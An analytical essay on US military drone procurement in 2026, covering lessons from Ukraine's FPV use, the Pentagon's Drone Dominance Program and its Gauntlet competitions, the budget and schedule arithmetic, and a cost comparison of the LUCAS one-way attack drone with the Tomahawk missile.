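Jamming is the largest single cause. A jammer drowns out the radio link between an ordinary FPV and its pilot with noise. Even without a jammer, the signal weakens in the last seconds before impact, as the drone descends behind trees, hills or buildings. Pilots sometimes get around this by making the drone climb, aiming it and letting it fall towards the target. Molloy reports that Ukrainian makers have also been adding software meant to hold the aim after the link fails. Connecting the drone to its pilot by cable solves the problem too, but the spool is heavy, the cable snags on trees, and soldiers with shotguns have shot down drones that had to fly slowly through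 woods.

Bad weather and darkness can stop even drones that cannot be jammed. Ice forms on propellers, cold drains batteries, and most FPVs cannot see at night, which lasts about 14 hours in a Ukrainian winter. In November 2025, Russian vehicles assaulted Pokrovsk in a dense fog that lasted several days. According to Molloy, Ukrainian drones would normally have destroyed the column.

The United States can buy 300,000 drones much faster than it can train people to fly them. Ukraine's basic course takes about five weeks, but Jajcay writes that real proficiency takes months and that experienced pilots still fly into trees and power lines. FPVs began as racing drones, which hobbyists built for agility rather than ease of use. Russia also hunts the pilots, and Molloy writes that they have become the first target on the battlefield.

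### Whether the lesson transfers

The most obvious objection is distance. Most FPVs fly 10 to 25 kilometres, and the longest-range fibre-optic ones perhaps 50. Jajcay cannot remember striking anything beyond the range of mortars. Such ranges are of little use over the sea distances of a war over Taiwan. Molloy nevertheless argues that Ukraine's model of many cheap strikes applies directly to the Indo-Pacific, but she has in mind drones with a range of 3,000 kilometres, naval drones and interceptors as well as small drones. The other types are a different purchase from small drones. Long-range drones also face stronger defences. Ukrainian officers told RUSI researchers that about 10% of them reach well-defended targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

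Watling's objection is about the kind of war Ukraine is fighting. It is defending a front that moves slowly, so its pilots can dig in, set up their antennas and learn the ground. It also turned to drones because it was short of other weapons and of infantry. Drones did not fill the gaps in the trenches, and small Russian groups now slip through. Watling argues that Ukraine made Russia's problem simpler as it came to depend on fewer kinds of weapon. His colleague Justin Bronk gives Western armies the same warning in Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*. Baker's *Drones haven’t won the fight in Ukraine* cites experts who call heavy drone use a workaround for weak points. An army with plenty of aircraft and artillery needs that workaround less. The Ukrainian units that Watling admires use drones alongside armour, artillery and infantry to attack, so none of this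 is a case against drones as such.

Ukraine's drones are built largely from Chinese parts. Ukrainian firms make only 25% of the flight controllers that the country's FPVs need and 14% of the motors and thermal cameras, according to Euromaidan Press. Molloy describes an almost total dependence on China for magnets, motors and processors. American law bars the Pentagon from relying on the same suppliers, and Senator Roger Wicker told the March hearing that American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much as Chinese ones. The Pentagon therefore cannot get Ukraine's price of $500 per drone, which depends on Chinese components.

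Most of these objections don't apply to the lesson Hegseth himself draws from the war, which is to build a system that adapts rather than rely on one type of drone. Vincent reports that Project Agincourt is supposed to link operators with entrepreneurs in fast cycles and move decisions and money closer to frontline units, much as Ukraine does. Hegseth's lesson is right, and it would apply in the Pacific as well as in the Donbas, but it doesn't justify any particular number of drones.

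Rapid feedback from combat is also the hardest part of the model to copy. Ukraine's designers learn each week what works because Russia is trying to defeat their drones and Ukrainian units use up more than 200,000 of them a month. American units have no enemy trying to defeat their drones, and the Pentagon holds its drone competitions every six months.

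## The Drone Dominance Program

The Pentagon holds those six-monthly competitions under the Drone Dominance Program. The plan to buy 340,000 drones for $1 billion, which Oliverio attributed to the Army, was the program's first version. The program's budget has since grown to $1.1 billion, while the number of drones officials promise has fallen to "over 200,000".

### The price problem

The programme goes back to President Trump's executive order of 6 June 2025. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2026, Senator Jack Reed noted that the order required the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to report within 90 days on which military programmes would be cheaper or more lethal if uncrewed systems replaced them. Reed asked whether Hegseth had submitted the report and what was in it, but none of the three witnesses answered him.

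In his memorandum of 10 July 2025, Hegseth ordered the military to build up American drone makers, arm combat units with a variety of cheap drones and use drones in all relevant combat training, according to West and Metz's written testimony, *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). Owen West, then Hegseth's senior adviser on the programme, and Travis Metz, then its manager, have since become director and deputy director of DIU. Hegseth said he had also moved authority over small drones from the Pentagon's bureaucracy to unit commanders, the U.S. Army reported, but commanders could do little with that authority while the drones cost so much.

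West told the senators that the military had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for the kind of small drone that adversaries buy for about $500. At $35,000 each, $1 billion would buy fewer than 30,000 drones. West did not say what either price included, and Senator Mazie Hirono put the American price at $10,000, so the American price could be anywhere from 20 to 80 times what adversaries pay. Senator Roger Wicker blamed Chinese subsidies and price-cutting, which had pushed American firms out of the civilian market and left them with too few customers to bring their costs down. The services then bought few drones because they were expensive.

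In the July 2025 reconciliation act, Congress gave the Pentagon money to break this cycle. Wicker said the act set aside $2.5 billion for small drones, including just over $1 billion for FPV drones. The Pentagon hopes that one large, temporary purchase will lower prices enough for the services to pay for later drones from their regular budgets.

### How the competitions work

The Pentagon is using an advance market commitment, in which the buyer announces a quantity and a price before the product is made in volume, then buys from whoever passes the test. Metz told the senators that this removes the "valley of death" because a company knows it will get an order if its drone performs well. Hicks had also tried to address that problem with Replicator.

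The rules for the second round are in S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), issued through a Navy contracting scheme for prototypes. The process runs as follows:

1. Officials post the prices and quantities. They offered $4,500 for a long-range drone that can strike 5 to 20 kilometres away, and $3,500 for a close-quarters drone that troops can fly into buildings and trenches. They planned to buy 30,000 of each.
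2. Companies bring at least 20 drones to a qualifying event at their own expense, and their own pilots fly them. A long-range drone has to cover at least 10 kilometres. A close-quarters drone has to enter a building through a window and reach the next room, amid radio interference like that of a city.
3. The best performers, about ten for each mission, get a paid order for 120 drones. A company that delivers late is disqualified and forfeits the payment.
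4. Troops train on the drones for about three days and then fly them in the Gauntlet, in scenarios that the companies have not fully seen beforehand.
5. The Pentagon publishes a ranking and places orders by rank, from 8,000 drones for first place down to 4,000 for fifth.

About six months later the Pentagon runs a harder round, in which it plans to buy more drones from fewer companies at lower prices. The Department of War says on the programme's website that companies that lose can apply again.

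Most of the financial risk falls on the manufacturers. In their first request to industry, officials wrote that vendors would "bear development and manufacturing risk" and be paid on delivery, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils Drone Dominance Program with ‘Gauntlets’* (2025). In the second round, companies have two and a half months to deliver half of an order and five months to deliver all of it. The Pentagon pays 20% less for late drones and can cancel any still undelivered after eight months. Senator Angus King liked that the Pentagon posted its prices in advance. He said that in his experience of large contracts, companies "miraculously" find a way to meet a number the buyer has set.

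Manufacturers have asked why so few of them win. At an industry conference covered in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*, Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who represents the programme on testing, said every additional model means more manuals, courses and spare parts for the troops. Ukrainian units have this problem with their "zoo of drones", he said. He also rejected the older practice of giving one company a $20 billion contract for a decade. He expected to fund nine to fifteen companies, with three to five winners for each of three missions, and advised the others to sell them components.

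### The four phases, as planned and as revised

The Pentagon's first plan, from December 2025, called for starting with 12 vendors and ending with five. The budget had reached $1.1 billion by the time officials opened the first phase to applicants later that month, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Seeks Solutions For $150 Million First Phase Of Drone Dominance Program*.

| Phase | Plan | Vendors | Drones | Price per drone |
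|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, February 2026 | First | 12 | 30,000 | $5,000 |
| | Actual | 11 | about 30,000 | about $5,000 |
| II, August–September 2026 | First | 5 to 12 | about 160,000 with Phase III | about $3,200 on average |
| | Revised | 9 | about 60,000 | $4,500 or $3,500, plus munitions |
| III, spring 2027 | First | 5 to 12 | counted with Phase II | counted with Phase II |
| | Revised | 3 to 5 per mission | more than Phase II | meant to fall |
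| IV, autumn 2027 | First | 5 | 150,000 | $2,300 |
| | Revised | about 3 to 5 | up to 150,000 | about $3,000 |
| Total | First | | about 340,000 | about $2,900 |
| | Revised | | over 200,000 | up to $5,500 |

The first-plan figures for Phases II and III come from subtracting Phases I and IV from the announced totals. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, gives the same figures for Phases I and IV as the U.S. Army.

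The change in the total was less abrupt than it looks, because officials used both numbers from the start. DefenseScoop and Maher (2025), in *Pentagon seeking industry input ahead of launching $1B drone dominance program*, reported that the request to industry of 2 December 2025 gave a goal of more than 200,000 drones by 2027. On 3 December, the Pentagon's news service gave a total of about 340,000. The higher number was the sum of the four planned phases, and the lower one was probably a minimum.

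By February 2026, West and Metz were promising Congress only the lower number, to be bought by January 2028. Wicker said in March that he still expected the higher number, 300,000, "by next year", and Hegseth repeated that figure in Singapore at the end of May. In June, the War Department went back to "more than 200,000" in *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026).

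The target price for the last phase has also changed. It was $2,300 in December. In March, Metz told King that the goal was less than $2,000, though he did not expect to match Chinese prices. By June, the target was about $3,000.

The programme's schedule makes Hegseth's promise of hundreds of thousands of drones "this year" hard to keep. According to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026), the last competition is due in autumn 2027. If the winners again have five months to deliver, their drones will arrive in 2028. By 30 September 2027 the programme can therefore supply about 90,000 drones from its first two phases, plus whatever arrives from the third. To reach 200,000 by then, the Pentagon would have to order about 110,000 in the third phase, nearly twice as many as in the second, and receive nearly all of them within months. That seems unlikely,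 so if Hegseth meant what he said, he must be relying partly on other purchases.

### What the money buys

The first plan averaged about $2,900 per drone. Spending $1.1 billion on 200,000 drones would average $5,500 each, or somewhat less if the program buys well over 200,000. The average has nearly doubled, but the two figures describe different purchases.

In the second phase, the posted price of a drone also covers one set of ground equipment for every 20 drones, spare parts, night vision for a fifth of the drones and training sessions at six bases. The munition costs another $3,250, which brings the price of a long-range drone with a warhead to $7,750, about fifteen times the $500 that West said adversaries pay.

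S2MARTS requires companies to supply munitions for at least 60% of the drones they deliver. Three-quarters of those munitions are live and the rest are for training. If every company supplies only the minimum, the 60,000 drones will arrive with 27,000 live warheads, enough to arm 45% of them, and 9,000 training munitions. The other 24,000 drones will have no munitions.

Metz told Hirono that he expected most of the drones to go into training exercises within months of delivery, and that proper training would use up hundreds of thousands a year. An army that is new to the weapon should crash many of them in practice. But those drones won't be available for combat, so the programme's total is a poor guide to how many the military would have when a war began.

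The cost of munitions also accounts for much of the reduction in the number of drones. The 60,000 drones in the second phase cost $240 million at the posted prices, and the minimum set of munitions adds $117 million, for a total of nearly $6,000 per drone. After the first phase ($150 million), the second phase and a small purchase of bomber drones ($32 million), about $560 million of the $1.1 billion would be left. If the price per drone before munitions falls to $3,000 and the share of drones with munitions stays the same, that money would buy about 113,000 more. This would bring the total to about 203,000, almost exactly the number officials now promise.

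On the same assumptions, a last phase of 150,000 drones would cost about $740 million. The Pentagon could afford that only if munitions became much cheaper or were funded from another budget. Separate funding is possible, since the rules for the third phase provide for some government-supplied munitions. The original plan seems to have left out munitions, because its final price of $2,300 per drone is less than a single munition costs now.

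DIU says the second-phase drones are "cheaper" than the first. This is true of the aircraft alone, whose average posted price fell from $5,000 to $4,000. It is harder to tell whether an armed drone has become cheaper, because munitions were optional in the first competition, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* (2026). In the spring, officials had told manufacturers to expect second-phase prices of $5,500 and $4,500, with no separate charge for the required munitions. The final prices are $1,000 lower, but munitions now add an average of $1,950 per drone.

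### Gauntlet 1

The Pentagon invited 25 vendors to the first competition, held at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and early March 2026. About 100 soldiers, Marines and special operations troops flew the drones after two hours of training on each system. In the long-range test they had to hit a target 10 kilometres away. They also searched a mock town for targets within about 5 kilometres, and each team used up ten drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. Companies could earn bonus points in an optional test with live munitions, in which their own pilots flew the drones.

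Evaluators scored accuracy, set-up time and the time it took to find the target. The troops were asked whether they would take the drone to war.

The British firm Skycutter won with 99.3 points, about 12 more than the Californian company Neros, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026). Skycutter flew the Shrike 10-F, an FPV drone that can trail a fibre-optic cable. A Skycutter executive told Axios that the firm had developed the drone with Ukraine's SkyFall, and that the two companies redesigned it without Chinese parts to meet the programme's rules. He thought many competitors had brought "quite overengineered solutions".

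Eleven companies received orders for a total of about 30,000 drones. Months later, DIU disclosed that only 24% of the drones in Gauntlet 1 had reached 10 kilometres, a distance that most Ukrainian FPVs can cover. Metz had told the senators that the Georgia forest was very difficult for radio links, which would explain some of the failures and the success of a drone on a cable. DIU did not say whether the 24% referred to individual aircraft or to models, but it is exactly six out of 25, so it may well refer to the vendors' models. In that case, at least five of the eleven companies won orders with drones that had not reached the target distance.

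The programme's officials acknowledged on its website that the ranking was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry" and that they were not always comparing like with like. A fixed-wing drone and a quadcopter behave very differently inside a building. Still, the test was a reasonable way to choose among drones that already existed. It was also quick, taking about three months from the Pentagon's first request to industry to a list of winners.

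### Gauntlet 2

For the second competition, 49 companies brought 79 systems to the qualifying event at Camp Grayling, Michigan, in June. Nineteen of the companies, with 23 models, went on to Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer. Troops flew 1,858 sorties there, about 80 for each model (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). All 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres.

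Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, won the long-range mission, followed by Hyperscale, Neros, Skycutter and Swarm Defense Technologies. Neros won the close-quarters mission, followed by ORQA US, XTEND Reality, Vector and ModalAI. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from these nine companies. Terrill reports orders for 8,000 drones from Perennial, which had one first place, and 14,000 from Neros, which had a first and a third. Both orders match the quantities posted in the rules.

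DIU compared the 15-kilometre result with the 24% from Gauntlet 1. The drones are very probably better, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement. Any long-range drone that could not fly 10 kilometres had already been eliminated in Michigan in June. In Gauntlet 1 every drone had to attempt both missions, while in Gauntlet 2 only those entered for long range had to fly far. The troops also had about three days to learn the systems instead of two hours, and no longer flew in the Georgia forest. DIU did not disclose how many models reached 20 kilometres, the upper end of the mission.

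The changes in the ranking are better evidence that companies are improving. Swarm Defense, XTEND and Vector won no orders in Gauntlet 1, but each won one six months later. Four earlier winners, Auterion, Ukrainian Defense Drones, Griffon Aerospace and Ascent AeroSystems, competed again and won none. Real competition like this is rare in defence procurement. It also weakens the stable demand on which the Pentagon is relying. Even if total demand is steady, banks will know that a company that builds a factory for one order cannot count on winning the next.

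### What the tests cannot show

Jamming brought down 31% of the drones that Jajcay's team used in Ukraine, and it is hard to reproduce on an American test range. Strong jammers can disrupt civilian aircraft and phone networks, so organisers need permission from the aviation and communications regulators each time. Burkardt told manufacturers that this process was slow and offered no quick solution. Officials planned for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force to join Gauntlet 2 and try to bring down the drones. That is a useful test, but the task force had weeks to work against these drones, while the Russian army has had years and has much more at stake.

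DIU has publicised how far and how often the drones flew, but not how often they hit their targets. The leaderboard ranks the companies, but the Pentagon does not share how it calculates the scores, so outsiders cannot determine the winner's hit rate.

There is even less evidence on warhead reliability. About a tenth of Jajcay's drones reached the target but failed to explode. Each company had to supply only ten live munitions for Gauntlet 2, so a model with a 10% failure rate would have roughly a one-in-three chance of showing no failures.

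The troops who flew in Gauntlet 1 were experienced drone operators, as Metz acknowledged, so their scores are a better guide to what specialists can do than to what ordinary infantry soldiers will manage. A company that can make 120 good drones may also struggle to make thousands. Neros has to deliver 2,800 a month for five months to fill its order on time. It was making 2,500 a month before it began work on a much larger factory, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*.

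Even a perfect score would be of limited value for a war over Taiwan. Metz told Hirono that many of the FPV drones he was testing "don't apply" to many missions in the Pacific because of the distances there.

### The bomber round and Phase III

In July 2026 the Pentagon expanded its original plan with Gauntlet 2.5, a competition for reusable bomber drones like Ukraine's Vampire. It wants 1,200 of them for $32 million, or about $27,000 each, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Launches New ‘Gauntlet’ Mission C Competition*. They will not count towards Hegseth's total, but they may be a better buy, as the Vampire's record in Ukraine also suggests. A bomber costs about as much as three and a half armed long-range drones, so it could pay for itself within a few successful missions, depending on the price of its bombs.

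Officials had planned the event for October but held it on 13 November at Camp Grayling. Eight vendors competed, six of them Ukrainian, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. One of the other two, Swarm Defense, had built its prototype in two and a half weeks.

Phase III is also under way. Companies could apply from 28 September to 13 October 2026, according to NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, the official page for applicants. Applications closed the day before Hegseth spoke of hundreds of thousands of drones. The two missions stay the same but the scenarios are more complex, and winners of Gauntlet 2 have a separate route into the competition. Officials have said they want to test the drones in unscripted fights and will offer companies a test site with satellite jamming and other defences that the companies could not set up themselves.

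### Senator Shaheen's objection

At the March hearing, Senator Jeanne Shaheen told the officials that their programme was too slow. About two weeks earlier, she and Senator Richard Blumenthal had been in a room full of drones in Odesa and had asked whether any were American. The Ukrainians said no, because American drones cost too much and were not advanced enough. American military staff in Eastern Europe had told her that nobody was in Ukraine to learn from its technology, and that Ukraine had become "a bad word in the Pentagon". She said the Ukrainians were changing their drones every two weeks, and she did not see how the United States could compete on a six-month schedule.

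West replied that he and Metz felt the same urgency. Metz said they had invited the best Ukrainian FPV companies to compete and that these companies had committed to moving their core manufacturing to the United States in the long run. Neither man addressed the six-month interval until Senator Mike Rounds raised it again. Metz then said that the Pentagon buys the aircraft every six months but that the software inside changes much faster, with companies often retraining their models every night or every week. West had told Reed earlier that the interval between competitions might also shrink.

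Blumenthal was not satisfied and asked whether the two men had been to Ukraine. Metz had never gone, though members of his team had, and West had not been there since 2018, four years before the full-scale invasion. Blumenthal said he did not know how anyone could run the programme without having visited.

Metz's answer is right about software that recognises a target or holds a course towards it, but the changes that mattered most in Ukraine were to hardware, such as radios for new frequencies and spools of fibre-optic cable. The programme's written rules are a better answer, because they allow a company to change its design in the middle of an order if it updates the manuals and training. Designs can therefore change sooner than the six months between purchases. Burkardt talks of a 45-day cycle for changes in what the drones must do.

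Still, a company has little reason to make such changes quickly. The price is fixed, so the company pays for any improvement itself and sees no return until the next competition. New parts must also meet the rules on Chinese components, and a new live munition needs a safety review. By contrast, a Ukrainian manufacturer that falls behind loses customers at the front within weeks.

Frequent, moderate orders are a sensible answer to this problem, because the Pentagon never commits to one design for long and troops use up the drones before they are badly out of date. The fourth phase does not follow this reasoning, because the Pentagon intends to place its largest order, for up to 150,000 drones, with the fewest companies, and it has no fifth round to correct a mistake.

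## The LUCAS drone and the case for replacing costly weapons

Even if the Drone Dominance Program fully succeeds, it will not show whether cheap drones can replace expensive weapons, because its drones attack targets such as trenches, which troops do not attack with cruise missiles. LUCAS is a better test because it flies hundreds of kilometres to hit targets that American commanders would otherwise attack with missiles or bombers. It costs about a fiftieth as much as a Tomahawk cruise missile, and US forces have fired it in a war. On paper, it is the cheaper way to hit many targets, even if the defender shoots down most of the drones. The Pentagon has released almost nothing about what the drones hit, so the combat record cannot yet confirm this.

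### A copy of the Shahed

SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, makes LUCAS. Brett Velicovich, a former US special operations soldier who founded a drone company, says in DefenseScoop's *After first combat appearance, LUCAS drones 'remain ready'* that the Americans copied the Shahed-136 from Iranian drones captured in Ukraine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* puts the Shahed's price at $20,000 to $50,000 and its range at up to 2,000 kilometres.

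LUCAS costs about as much as the drone it copies but flies less than half as far. DroneXL lists a maximum range of 718 kilometres, six hours of endurance and a payload of 18 kilograms. DefenseScoop's *DOD's arsenal of LUCAS drones 'in the dozens' amid their combat debut* gives the range as 500 miles, or about 800 kilometres. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* lists more than 650 kilometres for the FLM 136, a SpektreWorks aircraft that LUCAS probably resembles. It cruises at 137 km/h.

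Reported prices for the LUCAS run from $10,000 to $55,000. The range probably reflects different versions, since the same airframe can carry a warhead, a camera or radio relay equipment, or serve as a practice target. The higher figure is the safer estimate for an armed drone.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, got the drones first. On 3 December 2025 CENTCOM (2025) announced Task Force Scorpion Strike and the US military's first squadron of one-way attack drones, four months after Hegseth ordered the services to speed up their drone purchases. The Aviationist's *U.S. Establishes Task Force to Employ One-Way-Attack Drones in Middle East* (2025) dates the official photographs to 23 November, so the squadron was probably in the region before the announcement. On 16 December the Navy launched a LUCAS from the flight deck of the USS Santa Barbara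 in the Gulf, according to Forecast International's *LUCAS* (2025).

This was very fast for the Pentagon, partly because officials did not wait for a production line. "So, we shipped what we had," Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told DefenseScoop during the war that followed.

### The first combat use

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began Operation Epic Fury, an air campaign against Iran. Task Force Scorpion Strike fired LUCAS drones in the first wave, the first known use of long-range one-way attack drones in combat by an American force.

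The number of drones fired is still secret, and a CENTCOM spokesman declined to give it or to say how many remained. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said in a video on 3 March that the task force had launched "countless" drones, according to Aerospace America. Two days later Senator Jack Reed told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the strikes had included "hundreds of one-way attack drones", but he was describing American forces operating alongside Israel and may have included Israeli drones in the count. Michael then said that the American stock of LUCAS was "in the dozens" and that the drone was not yet in full-rate production.

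These statements are consistent if the task force had fired a few hundred drones by the time Michael spoke and had dozens left. Or it may only ever have had dozens. Either way, the drones did a small part of the bombing. *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts 13,629 strike munitions fired at more than 13,000 targets before the ceasefire. Three hundred drones would be about 2% of that munitions total.

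Even less is public about their effect. Army Recognition's *U.S. Conducts First Combat Use of LUCAS Kamikaze Drone*, citing open reporting, says the drones were launched from the ground, mostly at fixed military sites, and lists Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, and missile and drone launch sites. Velicovich thought Iran's Shahed factories were likely targets. Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology, 120-day edition* assumes the drones served mainly to saturate Iran's defences and leaves them out of its estimate of munitions costs. The drones may have done all of these things, but none of the three accounts rests on published strike data.

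Officials have instead praised the drones. Cooper called them "indispensable" in a congressional briefing, according to The Washington Times (2026), and Michael called them "a useful tool in the arsenal" while declining to discuss any target. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists LUCAS among the weapons used in the first 13 days, alongside B-2 bombers and F-35 fighters, and gives a single total of about 6,000 targets struck. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements how many drones reached their targets or what they destroyed.

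The US military has kept using one-way attack drones since the ceasefire. On 12 July it fired them together with one-way attack boats, which it had not used before, according to Egypt Independent's *US uses one-way attack sea drones for first time in Iran strikes* (2026). On 25 October Iran's army said it had shot down a LUCAS over the port of Bandar Abbas. Iran's state broadcaster published a photograph of what it said was the wreckage and mentioned an earlier shootdown in July, according to DeCamp's *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (2026). The United States had not confirmed the October loss. Two claimed shootdowns don't show how well LUCAS survives without the number of drones that got through.

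The US military kept firing expensive missiles during the Iran war. The Navy fired at least 850 Tomahawks in little more than a month, according to Navy Times' *Is the US running out of Tomahawk missiles* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says* reports that by late April the military had fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks and more than 1,000 JASSMs, which are cruise missiles launched from aircraft. LUCAS did not replace these missiles in Iran, but CENTCOM had too few of the drones to try, so the war doesn't show that LUCAS couldn't have replaced some of them.

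### What Central Command received in 2026

By the autumn CENTCOM had many more. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reprints a Pentagon release of 4 November. In it, the office of the portfolio manager for unmanned systems, which Hegseth created in June, announced that it had spent about $782 million during the year on the following deliveries to the region:

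- more than 24,000 counter-drone systems
- more than 1,300 one-way attack drones
- more than 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles

The 1,300 attack drones are about 5% of the total. The Pentagon did not say how many of them were LUCAS or break down the spending by type. If all of them were LUCAS at $55,000 each, they would have cost about $72 million, or 9% of the spending. The number grew from dozens in the spring to 1,300 in November, though Ukraine makes about that many long-range drones in four or five days.

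The release calls these systems "high-volume alternatives to legacy, multi-million-dollar exquisite munitions" ("exquisite" is Pentagon slang for advanced and very expensive). This exaggerates what the attack drones can do, since a LUCAS carries a warhead of about 40 pounds and a Tomahawk carries one in the 1,000-pound class. All 1,300 drones would carry about as much warhead weight as 52 Tomahawks, and the Navy fired nearly 20 times that many Tomahawks in six weeks.

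The war's best-supported example of a cheap weapon replacing a costly one comes from counter-drone defence. Early in the war the Army bought 13,000 Merops, small drones that chase and destroy other drones, at roughly $15,000 each, DefenseScoop reports. The alternative was often a Patriot missile at about $4 million. When a Merops brings down a Shahed, it does the same job as the missile for less than half a percent of the price.

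### Two kinds of cost exchange

Advocates of cheap drones often compare the price of an attacking drone with the price of the missile that stops it. Military Times' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026) puts the price ratio between a $4 million Patriot interceptor and a $35,000 Shahed at 114 to 1 in Iran's favour. That ratio can understate the defender's cost, because the defender sometimes needs a second missile. But it also leaves out the value of whatever the Shahed would have hit. Spending $4 million to save a radar worth far more, or a building full of soldiers, is worthwhile if there is no cheaper way to do it.

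The United States and its Gulf allies fired Patriot missiles at Shahed drones because they had too few cheap alternatives. There is no public account of what Iran fired at LUCAS drones, so it is unknown whether Iran faced the same problem.

Whether drones can replace expensive weapons, as Hegseth claims, depends on how much the United States would have to spend on each to be reasonably sure of destroying the same target. Comparing the price of one drone with the price of one missile isn't enough, because a slow drone with a small warhead fails more often.

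### LUCAS against the Tomahawk

Suppose each weapon has a probability p of reaching the target and working, and that each shot is independent of the others. The chance that one weapon fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all of n weapons fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. A commander who wants to succeed with probability P needs that chance of total failure to be no more than 1 − P. Taking logarithms gives the number of weapons:

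n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

The result has to be rounded up to a whole weapon, and the cost is that number times the price of each one.

The two weapons compare as follows.

| | LUCAS | Tomahawk |
|---|---|---|
| Price | up to $55,000 | about $2.6 million |
| Range | 650 to 800 km | about 1,600 km |
| Warhead | about 40 lb (18 kg) | 1,000-lb class (450 kg) |
| Cruising speed | about 137 km/h | about 880 km/h |

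The Tomahawk's price is a CSIS estimate, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *The U.S. Munitions Problem* (2026). The estimate may be low, since the economist Linda Bilmes puts the cost of replacing one at $3 million to $3.5 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon reveals total cost of Iran war is $25 billion so far*.

No public figure exists for either weapon's p in Iran, so the probabilities here are illustrative, though reported rates give them some basis. Some Gulf states reported intercepting 80 to 90% of what Iran fired at them, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, which would mean 10 to 20% got through. Ukrainian officers have said that about 10% of their long-range drones reach well-defended targets.

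If the commander wants a 90% chance of success and each Tomahawk has an 80% chance, the formula gives 1.4 missiles, so the commander fires two, for $5.2 million. The next table shows how many LUCAS drones are needed for the same 90% chance, first if one hit is enough and then if five hits are needed because each warhead is so small. The five-hit column uses the binomial distribution because the simple formula covers only the chance of at least one hit.

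| Assumed chance that each drone succeeds | Drones for one hit | Cost | Drones for five hits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | $220,000 | 14 | $770,000 |
| 20% | 11 | $605,000 | 38 | $2.1 million |
| 10% | 22 | $1.2 million | 78 | $4.3 million |
| 5% | 45 | $2.5 million | 158 | $8.7 million |

LUCAS is far cheaper than the Tomahawk against a target that one small warhead can destroy, even if nine drones in ten fail. It remains cheaper than two Tomahawks as long as more than about 2.4% of the drones succeed. If a Tomahawk had a 90% chance of success, one missile would be enough, and LUCAS would be cheaper only if more than about 5% of the drones succeeded.

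The case for the drone is weaker in the five-hit column. At a 10% success rate, the drones still cost less than two missiles, but a commander would have to launch 78 of them at one target. With 1,300 drones, CENTCOM could do that 16 times.

### Where the formula misleads

The assumption that shots are independent is the weakest part of the calculation. Drones of one type share their navigation, their speed and often their route, so whatever defeats one tends to defeat the rest. Suppose LUCAS succeeds 20% of the time because the defender's jammers work on four days out of five and stop every drone on those days. Eleven drones launched on the same day would then have a 20% chance of at least one success instead of 90%, and a hundred drones would have the same 20% chance. LUCAS is supposed to resist jamming, but the Pentagon has not disclosed how well it did in Iran.

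Dependence can also help the attacker. An air-defence battery with ten missiles ready to fire can stop at most ten drones before its crew reloads, so the eleventh has a much better chance than the first. Launching drones in one large group is therefore more effective than sending them a few at a time, which is the idea behind saturation.

Adding up hits is just as doubtful. Five small warheads may do as much damage as one large warhead to a row of parked aircraft or a fuel depot, where the damage spreads over an area. But five explosions that each fail to break through a concrete bunker achieve nothing, so the table's last columns don't apply to such a target.

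Seventy-eight drones also need launch rails, trucks, fuel and crews, and may take several hours to arrive. Including these support costs would raise the price of a LUCAS strike, but it would raise the price of a Tomahawk strike by more, because a Tomahawk is usually launched from a destroyer or submarine that cost billions of dollars, while a LUCAS can be launched from a truck. But the Navy owns the ships anyway, so the extra cost of firing from them is small.

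The best argument for LUCAS may be fast replacement rather than price. Small Wars Journal reports CSIS's estimate that the United States had a little over 3,100 Tomahawks before the war, used more than 1,000 of them in 39 days, and would wait about four years for new ones. At the same rate of fire, the remaining 2,100 would last less than three months. A drone that a factory can replace within months would be worth having at several times LUCAS's present price. SpektreWorks or another manufacturer still has to show that it can build LUCAS that quickly. CSIS noted after the ceasefire that the drone was not yet in serial production.

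### How cheap interceptors change the sum

Ukraine can now shoot down a Shahed for a tiny fraction of the price of a Patriot. Some of its interceptor drones cost as little as $1,000, and they brought down Shaheds in about 70% of attempts in February 2026, according to Military Times. LUCAS is shaped much like the Shahed and, judging by its published speed, appears no harder to catch.

If an opponent sends two such interceptors at every LUCAS, each interceptor succeeds 70% of the time independently of the others, and nothing else stops a drone, 9% of the drones get through. An American commander then needs 25 drones, costing $1.4 million, for a 90% chance of at least one hit. With three interceptors per drone, the commander needs 85 drones ($4.7 million). With four, the commander needs 284 drones ($15.6 million), which cost three times as much as the two Tomahawks. The opponent would spend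 about $1.1 million on interceptors in that last case.

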